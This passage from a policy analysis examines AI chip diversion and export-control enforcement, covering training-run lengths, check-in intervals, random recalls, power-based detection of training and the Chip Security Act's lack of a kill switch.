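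These trends may exaggerate how fast the largest runs are lengthening now. The period since 2020 begins with runs as short as GPT-3's 15 days, but every run of at least 10^25 FLOP in Epoch AI's table lasted between 89 and 104 days. If the length of the largest runs had grown by a factor of 1.4 a year from GPT-4 onwards, Grok 3 would have taken about six months.

### The newest runs

Developers of open models still publish enough information to estimate the size of a training run. The FLOP figures below use the rule of thumb and cover only pretraining.

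| Model | Tokens | Active parameters | Estimated FLOP | Days on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (China, July 2025) | 15.5 trillion | 32 billion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 10 |
| Trinity Large (United States, 2026) | 17 trillion | 13 billion | 1.3 × 10^24 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (China, 2026) | 32 trillion | 13 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (China, 2026) | 33 trillion | 49 billion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 32 |

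The inputs for the first model come from Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025). Given Trinity Large's result, all of these times should count as minimums. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training run is almost exactly the size of the 10^25 FLOP example above. Its pretraining would take about five months on a cluster the size of the one that trained V3.

A run can also fail. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* says DeepSeek tried harder than other Chinese companies to use Chinese-made chips, and that this probably led to a failed run that delayed V4 by months. It also says other Chinese developers rely on smuggled chips and on Nvidia chips located abroad, which they use remotely.

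Clusters for models like these are small enough to smuggle in one order. Arcee and DeepSeek each used 2,048 chips for the runs described here, and Mistral trained Mistral Large 3 on 3,000 H200s. CNAS reported a single smuggling order for 2,400 H100s, enough to repeat the DeepSeek-V3 run in about 48 days.

No company has published how much computing it used to train its closed frontier models of 2026. For Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. The newest entry in Epoch AI's table of run lengths is from July 2025. Some open releases also come with few details at first. Kimi announced that Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, but said it would describe the training in a later report.

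The size of the closed runs can only be estimated by extending the trend. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train the largest models grew by a factor of about 4.2 a year. If that growth continued after Grok 3, the largest runs by autumn 2026 would be between 3 and 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which would take 100,000 H100-class chips about three years. The 5 × 10^26 FLOP example is therefore probably well below the frontier, though nobody outside the companies can confirm this.

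### How long a run is worth continuing

A developer who starts a long run commits to the methods and chips it has on the first day. If it waited, it would have less time left but could work more efficiently. Epoch AI used this trade-off to estimate the longest run worth doing. If efficiency grows by a factor g each year and the developer has a fixed deadline, the best length is:

longest worthwhile run = 1 ÷ ln(g) years

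Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that the computing a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold a year, so g is about 4.05. The formula then gives a limit of 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's range is 6.1 to 14.2 months, and it expects frontier runs to reach the limit in about May 2027.

For a diverter who has one batch of smuggled chips and can't count on getting better ones, only the algorithms improve. With g = 3, the limit rises to about 11 months. A diverter therefore has reason to accept a longer run than an ordinary company would.

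*Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* argues that two of the model's assumptions are false and that past runs don't support its account of how developers choose a run's length. Most past runs are within the limits the model predicts, but this is weak support because nearly all of them are much shorter. A six-month check-in interval is longer than any language-model run in the table above, but could be shorter than a frontier run at the predicted limit.

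### Stopping and resuming a run

A diverter doesn't have to finish a run between two check-ins, because training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights and the other values it needs to continue. After an interruption, the software loads the latest checkpoint and repeats the steps that came after it. *TierCheck* (2026), which tests ways of saving checkpoints, reports a recovery time of about 33 seconds for one existing system, roughly half of it spent loading the checkpoint and the rest repeating lost steps. Restarting a cluster after moving it takes far longer, but nearly all of that is handling time.

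Developers routinely rely on checkpoints. When V4's training became unstable, DeepSeek's software automatically went back to a slightly earlier state and continued in a safer mode. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes how Arcee prepared spare machines and made restarts faster because it expected the new B300s to fail often.

A run can also continue on different chips. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) reports moving two models to faster GPUs partway through training because time was short. Those models needed only 340 and 400 GPU-hours, so they show that switching chips is possible but not how hard it is with thousands of chips. Epoch AI thinks developers could add newly bought chips to a large run with some engineering effort. A diverter whose chips arrive in batches could therefore start with the first delivery and speed up as the others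 come.

Suppose a diverter has 10,000 chips and brings them back for monthly check-ins. In the best case estimated earlier, the chips can compute for 10 to 12 days a month. A 10^25 FLOP run needs 33 days of computing, so it would take three or four months instead of one. The check-ins make the run slower and more expensive, but the diverter keeps all the progress. A diverter who never returns the chips loses even less, since an alarm alone doesn't stop them.

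Checkpoints have limits in very large clusters, where something is nearly always broken. *SPARe* (2026) considered clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs under deliberately harsh conditions. A system that relied only on checkpoints completed a few steps in the time that systems that also duplicated some of the work took to finish the whole run. This problem comes from constant unplanned failures, so a few planned stops a year would cause a large diverter little disruption beyond the move itself.

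### Better algorithms shorten the same run

Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of performance with less computing. Epoch AI's estimate of 3 times a year has a range from 2 to 6. If a model needs a 165-day run on 100,000 chips today, an equally capable model would later need:

| Years from now | Algorithms improve 2 times a year | 3 times | 6 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 165 days | 165 days | 165 days |
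| 1 | 83 days | 55 days | 28 days |
| 2 | 41 days | 18 days | 5 days |
| 3 | 21 days | 6 days | less than 1 day |

A fixed interval therefore gets looser every year. Suppose a regulator decides that 20 days of unobserved work is the most it can tolerate. With a 10-day move and no grace period, a 30-day interval allows exactly that much. A year later, a diverter can do the same work in 6.7 days, so the interval would have to fall to 16.7 days. After two years it would have to be 12.2 days. In general:

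interval after t years = W ÷ 3^t + m

where W is the tolerable working time today and m is the move time. The interval gets closer and closer to the move time but never has to be shorter, because a chip that is still in transit can't compute however good the algorithms are. An interval no longer than the fastest move is the only kind that better algorithms don't weaken, although faster freight or installation still could.

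This progress is uneven. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* points out that DeepSeek-V3 needed about an eleventh of the GPU-hours of Llama 3.1-405B, which came out five months earlier and performed about as well or worse. That is a far faster improvement than 3 times a year. Part of the gap probably reflects Meta's choice not to use a mixture-of-experts design, and some people doubt DeepSeek's reported numbers.

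DeepSeek's own newer models suggest slower progress. In its tests, the pretrained version of V4-Flash beat the older V3.2's on 17 of 24 benchmarks with about a third of the active parameters. But V4-Flash trained on more than twice as much text as V3, so by the rule of thumb it needed only about a quarter less computing than V3. V4-Flash is also the better model, so the reduction for a fixed level of performance is larger than that.

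Better algorithms have not necessarily made frontier runs shorter, because companies have used them to train better models while also using more computing. A regulator who wants to prevent a diverter from matching the frontier should plan for runs of about three months or longer. Preventing a diverter from reaching last year's level is much harder and may not depend on chips at all, because the diverter could download a model instead of training one. DeepSeek has released the weights of V4-Pro, which DeepSeek estimates is 3 to 6 months behind the best closed models in reasoning.

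Developers who adapt an existing model can skip most of the work of training one from scratch. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports about 53,000 GPU-hours for a model focused on Indian languages, whose developers used continued pretraining, meaning they trained an existing model further. The total excludes tests and discarded runs. That much computing would take just over two days on 1,000 chips.

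## Staggered, random and short-notice check-ins

Nearly every training run described above used hundreds or thousands of chips, so a diverter who wants to train a model has to hide the absence of a whole fleet. That is harder than hiding one missing chip, because a single overdue chip can expose the rest. With a 30-day interval, the regulator could discover a missing fleet within minutes or only after 30 days, depending on how it arranges the due dates.

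### Spreading the due dates

Suppose a regulator sets a 30-day interval for 10,000 chips and spreads their due dates evenly over the month. About 333 chips are due each day, or one every 4.3 minutes. If all 10,000 leave together, the first missed check-in comes within about four minutes. If all the chips had the same due date and left together just after it, the first missed check-in would come about 30 days later.

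A careful diverter would instead move each chip straight after its own check-in. With a 90-day interval and a 10-day move, the first chips leave on day 0 and start work on day 10. They miss their next check-in on day 90. By then, chips that left on day 40 have worked for 40 days, and chips that left after day 80 haven't started. The share of the fleet at work rises steadily from nothing on day 10 to 80/90, or 89%, on day 90. On a graph this is a triangle 80 days wide and 0.89 high, and its area is half of 80 × 0.89, or about 36 fleet-days. (A fleet-day is the whole fleet working for one day.) In general:

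fleet's unobserved work with staggered check-ins = (I − m)² ÷ (2I)

With a shared due date, every chip works for the full 80 days, for a total of 80 fleet-days. The table gives the same comparison for other intervals, still assuming a 10-day move. Its last column adds a one-week grace period, which changes I − m in the formula to I + g − m.

| Interval | Shared due date | Staggered | Staggered, 7 days' grace |
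|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 20 fleet-days | 6.7 | 12.2 |
| 90 days | 80 fleet-days | 36 | 42 |
| 180 days | 170 fleet-days | 80 | 87 |

Staggering check-ins cuts the unobserved work by about two thirds at a 30-day interval and by a little over half at 90 and 180 days. It adds almost no burden to a ping system. A one-week grace period nearly doubles the work a diverter can do at the 30-day interval but makes little difference at the longer ones.

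Staggering protects much less against someone who diverts only part of a fleet. If an owner has 10,000 chips and a 90-day interval, 1,000 of them check in during any nine days. If those 1,000 leave one after another, they work for an average of 75.5 days before the first is overdue, almost as long as with a shared due date.

Staggering also doesn't stop returning diversion, because each chip still gets I − 2m days of work per cycle. With a 90-day interval, a diverter with 10,000 chips would have to send out and bring back about 111 chips, or 14 servers, every day. Those loads are quicker to handle than 1,250 servers at once, but the diverter would have to pull servers out of a running cluster every day until the training finished. It is unclear whether that would be easier than moving everything four times a year.

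### Checks at random times

Both of these weaknesses exist because the diverter knows the due dates. Suppose the landmark servers instead contact each chip at random moments, on average once every I days, and that a recent check doesn't make the next one any less likely. Then:

chance that one chip escapes for t days = e^(−t/I)

where e is about 2.718. If checks average one every 30 days, a chip has a 72% chance of getting through a 10-day absence unnoticed. The chance is 37% for 30 days and 5% for 90 days.

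For a single chip that leaves for good, random checks are slightly worse than fixed ones. The chip works for an average of I × e^(−m/I) days before its first check, where I is the average interval and m is the length of the move in days. For a 30-day average and a 10-day move, that is 21.5 days, compared with 20 under a fixed interval. The difference matters more when checks are frequent. A fixed weekly interval leaves no working time after a 10-day move, but with random checks that average one a week, 24% of chips would go more than 10 days without a check and so get some work done.

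A regulator can avoid this by setting a fixed maximum interval between check-ins and adding random checks within it. According to Baker, the IAEA similarly supplements its scheduled nuclear inspections with randomly timed ones.

Random checks are much more effective against groups of chips. If n chips are away for t days and each is checked every I days on average, the chance that none of them receives a check is e^(−nt/I). For 100 chips and a 30-day average interval, that chance is under 4% after one day. With 1,000 chips away, one of them receives a check every 43 minutes on average. Random timing also means that picking chips that have just checked in no longer helps.

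This works only if the servers contact each chip at a different random moment. If they contact a whole data centre at once, 1,000 missing chips are no easier to detect than one, and a one-day absence has a 97% chance of going unnoticed.

### How much notice the owner gets

When checks are unannounced, an owner who has diverted a chip has only the notice period to bring it back. If the trip home takes longer than that, any check that arrives while the chip is away exposes the diversion. If the trip is shorter, the owner can leave the chip abroad until a request comes, return it in time and pass every check. In that case, the average interval affects only how often the chip has to travel, so monthly requests are no better at exposing the diversion than yearly ones.

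The notice period therefore has to be shorter than the fastest trip home. That trip takes one to two days by air, so a 24-hour notice period would be fairly safe and a 48-hour one only marginal.

A grace period for random pings has the same effect as advance notice. If a chip can miss pings for a week before anyone reacts, its owner has a week to bring it back, and a fast move of 1,000 chips takes about four days. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposes comparing readings over hours or days before flagging a chip. A window of hours would be short enough to prevent owners from diverting chips and returning them in time, but several days might not be.

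The IAEA has also shortened the notice it gives before inspections. Baker notes that inspectors must normally give at least 24 hours, but states that have accepted the Additional Protocol, a set of stronger inspection rules, agree to two hours at declared sites, or less in exceptional cases. Facilities that handle some materials must also declare each delivery and hold it for a set time, during which inspectors may arrive at short notice. A similar rule could help with AI chips still in their boxes. The buyer would declare a delivery and keep it at the declared address for, say, two weeks.

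### Recalling chips at random

Avellar and Grunewald propose short-notice checks that don't require an inspector to travel. BIS or an accredited auditor would pick serial numbers at random from a central registry and give the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would check each chip against the records and send it back. A missing, late or tampered-with chip would lead to further investigation or an on-site audit.

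The short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country. The proposal mentions both shipping within 24 to 48 hours and late arrivals, so a rule would have to specify whether the chip must be shipped or delivered by the deadline. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest requiring an established courier, which would make it harder to send the chip from somewhere else.

The posts would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a swapped serial number or a replica. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. BIS could lend the owner a replacement from a reserve stock while a chip is away. Recalls would be more disruptive for the newest hardware, because an NVL72 rack has four GPUs to a tray and recalling one would probably mean removing all four.

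### How many chips to sample

Shavit's 2023 scheme for catching forbidden training runs includes a sampling formula that a regulator could adapt to missing chips.

In his scheme, each chip saves a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory at random moments, on average f times a day. An inspector can later use the fingerprint to find out what the chip was training. The inspector samples chips once per monitoring period, which lasts T_m days, and wants a probability p of catching a run of H FLOP within one period of its end. If each chip does a FLOP a day and the run lasts T days, the run needs at least H ÷ (aT) of the owner's C chips. A sampled chip is incriminating only if it took part in the run and saved a fingerprint, which has probability:

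q = H ÷ (aTC) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m))

The inspector then needs this many samples per period:

samples = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q) × T_m ÷ T

The factor T_m ÷ T reduces the number for runs that last several monitoring periods. Shavit's worked example uses H100s, a 30-day run, a 30-day monitoring period, one fingerprint every ten days and a 90% chance of detection.

| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s needed for 30 days | Samples a year from 100,000 chips | Samples a year from 10 million chips |
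|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 120 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.6 × 10^24 (PaLM) | 990 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 3,800 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 49,000 | 60 | 6,020 |

Large runs are the easiest to catch because they occupy more of the chips. The figures are cautious because Shavit assumes that every chip runs at its peak speed. At 35% utilisation, a run would occupy nearly three times as many chips, so inspectors would need fewer samples. The 60 in the bottom row is higher than the roughly 45 that his formula gives.

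Shavit's inspectors can check a chip after training ends because the fingerprint stays on it, so his monitoring period can be a regular 30 days. A location check has no such record to look for, so it must either come as a surprise or be repeated at intervals too short for a chip to be moved away and returned. Shavit's scheme would also need new logging firmware on the chips, but a recall would not.

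The two kinds of inspection still have a lot in common. Shavit's inspectors would confirm each chip's serial number, partly to make sure the owner hasn't secretly resold it. The owner could send chips to a neutral site instead of letting inspectors in.

For a recall, the fingerprint term drops out, because sampling a missing chip is enough to expose it. The formula then matches the earlier one for finding dummy servers in a warehouse, with missing chips in place of dummy servers. A regulator that recalled 29 out of 10,000 chips each month would therefore probably notice the loss of 1,000 within a month, even though it would recall any particular chip only about once in 29 years.

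Super Micro's customer Company-1 would have been a good target for random recalls. If at least a fifth of its servers went to China, as the alleged values imply, recalling 14 at random would have had about a 95% chance of including a missing one.

Small diversions from large stocks are much harder to find. If 1,000 chips are missing from a country with a million, 29 recalls a month have only a 29% chance of finding a missing chip within a year. Recalls work best when the regulator already has a reason to choose a particular owner or reseller.

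Avellar and Grunewald argue that recalls would add little to the work of data centres, which already replace failed chips. They cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, which found that staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, an owner of 10,000 chips replaces 45 a year. Recalling 29 a month would remove 348 a year, nearly eight times as many. Their argument holds when a large national stock is sampled lightly, but not when an owner is under close scrutiny.

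### How many overdue chips should count as an alarm

Honest owners miss check-ins too. The 0.45% replacement rate leaves out the many more chips that go offline temporarily. Imbue expected about 3% of its machines to break every week, and most of those would return after a repair. A replaced chip never checks in again, so the owner has to report it. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* would require reports when a chip is legitimately offline, for example after resale or decommissioning.

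Suppose an owner of 10,000 chips forgets to report its replacements. About 3.7 chips would then become overdue in each 30-day interval. If a single overdue chip counted as an alarm, this honest owner would trigger a false alarm every eight days. If the threshold were ten overdue chips in an interval, and the failures were independent, false alarms would occur about once in 17 years.

A threshold of ten overdue chips delays detection very little when a large fleet disappears. If all 10,000 chips left at once under staggered 30-day check-ins, ten would be overdue after about 43 minutes. If 1,000 left, it would take about seven hours. Any grace period adds to these times.

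However, a patient diverter can stay below the threshold. Taking five chips a month would usually look like ordinary breakage and would yield 60 a year. Seventeen such sites could supply about 1,000 chips a year, so the regulator should also count overdue chips by seller and by country. Shavit describes a similar problem, in which companies each contribute a few chips to one forbidden run, and suggests that inspectors treat them as a single owner.

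Power cuts and firewall errors are harder to allow for, because they stop a whole data centre from checking in at once. With 333 chips due each day, an outage would pass the threshold of ten within an hour, just as a theft would. After an outage, though, the chips come back online. A fast round trip for 1,000 chips takes about eight days, so a cluster that responds again after three days can't have done any work abroad. Until the chips respond, the regulator can't tell an outage from a permanent departure by pings alone. A live video tour could help sooner. Avellar and Grunewald describe one in which an auditor tells staff which racks to show, though they warn that an owner could stage or fake the footage.

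Nuclear inspectors base their detection threshold on the harm a diversion could do. They aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one weapon, which Baker gives as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For the most sensitive materials, the IAEA wants at least a 90% chance of detecting such a loss at a declared site. Critics argue that a weapon might need only a half to an eighth of these amounts. Yugoslavia and South Korea reportedly diverted material from safeguarded sites in amounts far smaller than the system was designed to detect.

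A significant quantity of chips might be around 2,000, the number DeepSeek used to train V3. That is a reasonable standard for judging whether the whole system works, but it is far too high a threshold for starting inquiries, because someone who took 1,900 chips would never reach it. Each chip has its own identity, so a registry can track every overdue, unexplained chip, even when there are too few to raise an alarm.

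### Detecting training from a building's power use

Check-ins show where chips are, and a power meter may be able to show that they are training a model. Chips in a large training run compute together, then exchange results, about once a second, and the building's power draw rises and falls in the same rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that follows this rhythm even as it drifts.

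When the operator made no attempt to hide, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The operator's best defence was to vary the amount of work in each step. One version delayed detection, but the method still flagged 68% of runs within an hour and all within six hours. A stronger version escaped detection in 13% of runs after a full day, but in small tests it needed 93% more computing to train a model equally well. The false-alarm target for these longer observations was 0.1% per run.

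All the power readings were simulated, and the researchers had no measurements from a real multi-GPU site to check them against. The method detects a rhythm in the readings, but other regular workloads can also trigger it, so a detection doesn't prove that training was the cause.

The method depends on access to the site. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the inspectors own a tamper-evident meter at the data centre, which takes at least two readings a second and which the operator can't interfere with. A diverter's secret data centre would have no such meter. So power data could help inspectors monitor a known site whose owner has agreed to inspection, but they can't use it to find chips that have gone elsewhere.

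## What a missed check-in sets in motion, and how fast

A diverted chip keeps computing after it misses a check-in. Someone has to decide that its absence is suspicious, find out what happened, and then do something that affects the diverter. If confirming the diversion takes c days after the alarm, and the response takes another r days, a chip that leaves for good gets:

working time until the response, one way = I + g + c + r − m

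Shortening the interval, the grace period, the confirmation or the response by one day cuts the diverted chip's work by one day. But the formula holds only if the response stops the chip. If nothing stops it, the interval limits how long the diversion stays secret but not how long the chip runs.

### A 165-day run with monthly check-ins

A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes 165 days on 100,000 H100-class chips. Suppose a diverter starts moving the chips right after a check-in and takes 10 days. Without an effective response, training runs from day 10 to day 175, whatever the check-in interval. With check-ins every 30 days, the authorities could know on day 30 that the chips were missing, 145 days before training ends. With weekly check-ins they could know on day 7, and with half-yearly ones on day 180, five days after training ends.

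Now suppose that a response stops the chips 60 days after the due date, following 7 days of grace, 14 of confirmation and 39 of response. The chips stop on day 90, having worked for 80 days, or 48% of the run.

In those 80 days, the chips could still perform about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly two thirds of Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 3's training compute. A diverter who expected the authorities to act around day 90 could plan a run of that size from the start, or save a checkpoint and finish the larger run on other chips.

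Cutting the check-in interval from 30 days to 7 would reduce the 80 days of work to 57. Cutting the delay after the due date from 60 days to 14 would instead reduce them to 34, so the slower the response, the more a regulator gains by speeding it up first.

Moving this many chips would take more than ten days. If the move took the typical 47 days estimated earlier, the chips would miss their check-in before they started training, and they could work for only 43 days before a response on day 90.

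### How long each step takes

The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposes a ping system that would wait hours or days before raising an alarm. It also recommends further checks before a formal investigation, such as tracing the signal's route through the network and asking internet providers about their networks. Tracing a route is quick, but a provider could take days to answer. A silent chip gives no signal to analyse, so neither check helps much and the owner has to explain the silence.

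The company that runs the checks would probably hear that explanation before BIS did. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, describes a system with no live data feed to the government. Companies would receive the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The document also argues that chip companies profit from every sale, wherever the chip ends up. That is a reason to doubt they would report quickly without a deadline, and the June wording doesn't require one.

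BIS would then have to investigate with few people. In July, the head of BIS told Congress that its enforcement unit had 299 positions and that it had 25 enforcement officials overseas (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). He asked for 669 and 65, and said his staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. The overseas number had grown from 11 in 2025, according to a bill summary on congress.wiki. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* describes a single officer covering all of South-East Asia and Australia, though BIS may have added others there since.

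BIS officers made more than 1,400 end-use checks in the 2024 financial year, according to congress.wiki. These checks cover exports of every kind and examine whether buyers are following the rules and haven't diverted the goods. If a million chips abroad had to check in, and owners replaced 0.45% of them a year without reporting it, 4,500 chips a year would stop checking in for innocent reasons. That is more than three times the number of end-use checks. BIS couldn't visit them all, so someone would have to clear most of them remotely.

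The bill itself would add few staff. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the version the House committee approved in March would create work for 10 full-time employees, who would write rules, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The office did not list following up missed check-ins among their tasks, and it expected the bill to expose very few additional people or companies to penalties.

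Remote methods could speed up confirmation. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting with pings and using video or site inspections when something looks wrong. A recall with a 24- to 48-hour deadline could settle most doubts within a week. Avellar and Grunewald would also let accredited private auditors do much of the work, but no accreditation system exists yet.

Formal penalties take much longer. BIS doesn't seem to publish how long its cases last. In the chip cases described earlier, public charges came between ten months and about three years after shipment, although this includes time before anyone suspected a crime. The law firm Torres Trade Law expects that more staff would help BIS develop enforcement actions faster. BIS can impose civil penalties on foreign resellers on its own, but a criminal case requires the Justice Department to obtain an indictment and then extradition, as Avellar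 and Grunewald explain.

The next table gives rough guesses of how long each step before any formal penalty would take. The fast column assumes that the rules set deadlines and that everyone meets them.

| Step | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging the chip | 1 day | 7 days |
| The company's own checks and its report to BIS | 2 days | 30 days |
| Recall, video tour or site visit | 3 days | 60 days |
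| Seller stops further deliveries | 1 day | 30 days |
| Total after the due date | 7 days | 127 days |

The 60-day response in the example falls between the two totals. But stopping deliveries doesn't stop chips that have already arrived, and American agents can't seize servers from a data centre in China. Ending the run within 60 days would require help from the government where the chips were, or a way to disable them remotely.

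### No kill switch in the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Congress is close to passing, would not provide a way to disable chips. Under the June wording in Huizenga, the Act may not be interpreted as directing the Secretary of Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.

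Supporters present this as a selling point. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund stresses that a chip with ping software would keep processing AI work as designed even if someone moved it. It also describes the bill as forbidding kill switches, which slightly overstates the clause. The clause says only that the Act doesn't direct the Secretary to require one, and a separate line preserves the Secretary's other enforcement powers. Commerce could perhaps try to require a shut-off mechanism under older export law, but that would be strange after Congress had passed the bill on these terms.

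### Licences that expire

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the Act, planned a bill in 2025 to stop chips from starting up if they weren't properly licensed under the export controls, Reuters reported. The June wording does not include that requirement. Foster now says he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and each chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect, as Infobae also reports.

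A chip whose licence runs out on a calendar date stops without anyone having to confirm or respond to a missed check-in. The table shows this for the 165-day run, again with a 30-day interval and a 10-day move, assuming that a diverted chip can't renew its licence.

| What happens | Last day of work | Days worked | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody stops the chips | 175 | 165 | 100% |
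| A response stops them 60 days after the due date | 90 | 80 | 48% |
| The licence expires 7 days after the due date | 37 | 27 | 16% |
| The licence expires on the due date | 30 | 20 | 12% |
| The chip needs a new licence each time it starts up | none | 0 | 0% |

A diverter whose chips stopped after 20 days could save a checkpoint and continue on a fresh batch. Finishing the run would take nine batches of 100,000 chips, more than anyone could plausibly smuggle. A smaller run could still finish within one batch's 20 days, since 100,000 chips can perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

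The last row may be the closest to Foster's plan, but he hasn't published the details. A chip has to be switched off to travel, so a licence check at start-up would follow every move, whatever the check-in interval. It would also cover chips that are shipped to China unopened and never make a first check-in. If the check happened only when a chip joined a network, and the chip could keep its old licence, a diverter might gain more time.

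Any such rule would come too late for chips already in use. O'Gara and colleagues note that changes to chip hardware or software take a long time to reach commercial production, and that the mechanism would need strong protection against tampering. If a diverter broke that protection, the first row of the table would apply again. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* would allow automatic throttling or deactivation only after the location checks had been thoroughly tested, because a false alarm would then shut down an honest owner's chips. A longer grace period would make such mistakes rarer but give a diverter more time.

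### What slower penalties can still do

Most diverters want more chips later, so officials have some power over them even when they can't reach the chips already diverted. Suppose a smuggler receives 1,000 chips a month and sends them all on. If deliveries stop 60 days after the first missed check-in, the smuggler gets about 3,000 chips with a 30-day interval and 8,000 with a 180-day one. A shorter interval can therefore greatly reduce the number of chips a smuggler gets through repeat orders, even if it does nothing to shorten a training run on chips already delivered. For chips that never check in, the deadline for the first check-in takes the place of the interval.

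Deliveries can stop before a court gets involved. Avellar and Grunewald explain that a seller is generally not liable for what happens to its chips after a distributor resells them, unless it knows that the distributor means to divert them. But BIS guidance requires exporters to look into red flags rather than avoid finding out. An unexplained missed check-in would presumably be a red flag, so a seller who kept shipping to the same customer would be taking a legal risk from that day. Under the June wording, a breach of the Act or its regulations would also count as an export control violation. If the rules made check-ins compulsory, officials might be able to penalise an owner for missing one without first proving where the chip went.

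Governments can also halt sales more broadly. Tom's Hardware reports that a bipartisan group of senators has asked the Commerce Department to suspend licences for Nvidia's AI chips to China and to intermediaries. That would be quicker than building a case against each smuggler, but it would also penalise honest buyers.

Losing access to spare parts does little damage within a single run. At the 0.45% annual replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose about 200 in 165 days, and a diverter could bring that many spares. The damage grows over time, though. If machines broke at Imbue's rate of 3% a week, and if, for illustration, one in ten of those faults could be fixed only with the manufacturer's help, a diverter without that help would lose about 7% of the machines over 165 days and nearly half over four years.

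Exposing the intermediaries probably does more. Investigators can trace a missing chip to its last registered buyer, then look at what else that buyer has bought. The June wording would let the Secretary keep a record of every covered chip's location and user but wouldn't require it, and Rehman argues that it should. Without the record, BIS would have to reconstruct the chain of sales each time.

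Smugglers can replace an exposed company. The head of enforcement at BIS testified that violators use increasingly complex international networks to disguise what they do (Peters 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). They may also have shipped many chips by the time anyone catches them. One ring that the Justice Department said it had shut down in December 2025 had exported at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Amo. At about $35,000 a chip, that is roughly 4,600 chips, more than twice as many as DeepSeek used to train V3.

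Fines matter mainly to companies that do business with the United States. The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the illegal transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. Peters told Congress that this was too little to deter violators. If officials caught one shipment in ten and always imposed the maximum, a large smuggler would pay an average of 20% of the value of its shipments. A smuggler with a higher profit margin would still make money, unless the risk of prison deterred it. Fines are more serious for a large supplier. Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay $252 million, the legal maximum in its case. A supplier facing a fine that large has good reason to cut off a customer soon after a missed check-in.

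## Which interval lengths constrain which diverters

A check-in interval can stop a laboratory from finishing a half-completed training run, which still needs the chips for months. The same interval can have no effect on a smuggler who collects payment on delivery, before any check-in is due.

### Four kinds of diverter

A diverter is strategically meaningful if it gathers enough chips to train or run models that matter to a rival government, or supplies someone who does. Any minimum number of chips is a judgement, but BIS has set a threshold for a related purpose. Its November rule on remote access requires a licence once a data centre gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That many chips could repeat the DeepSeek-V3 training run in about five months.

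Smaller diversions can still matter because of who receives the chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. But 56 missing chips spread over several sellers are hard to tell from ordinary breakage, so check-ins are a poor way to find them.

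| Diverter | Chips | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Reseller | Hundreds or thousands per order | Payment on delivery |
| Laboratory with a small run | 10,000 | One run of 10^25 FLOP, lasting 33 days |
| State-backed laboratory with a large run | 100,000 | One run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, lasting 165 days |
| Operator | 750 or more | To serve models or run experiments for as long as possible |

Resellers make their money quickly. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists one order of about 2,000 chips that cost around $50 million and sold for $103 million. Detecting a missed check-in a month later doesn't recover any of that money. By then there may be nobody to question, because Grunewald told Transformer that the shell companies that buy the chips disappear. Huang told senators that the smuggling happens "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The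 Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

An operator values each day of computing about equally and doesn't need to complete a fixed amount, so a shorter interval reduces its gain gradually and never makes the whole plan fail.

The two laboratories are simplified in one respect, because real laboratories seldom divert chips themselves. In every diversion case that Epoch AI knows of, the chips went through middlemen, and selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal inside China. A missed check-in would usually expose the reseller while the laboratory kept using the chips.

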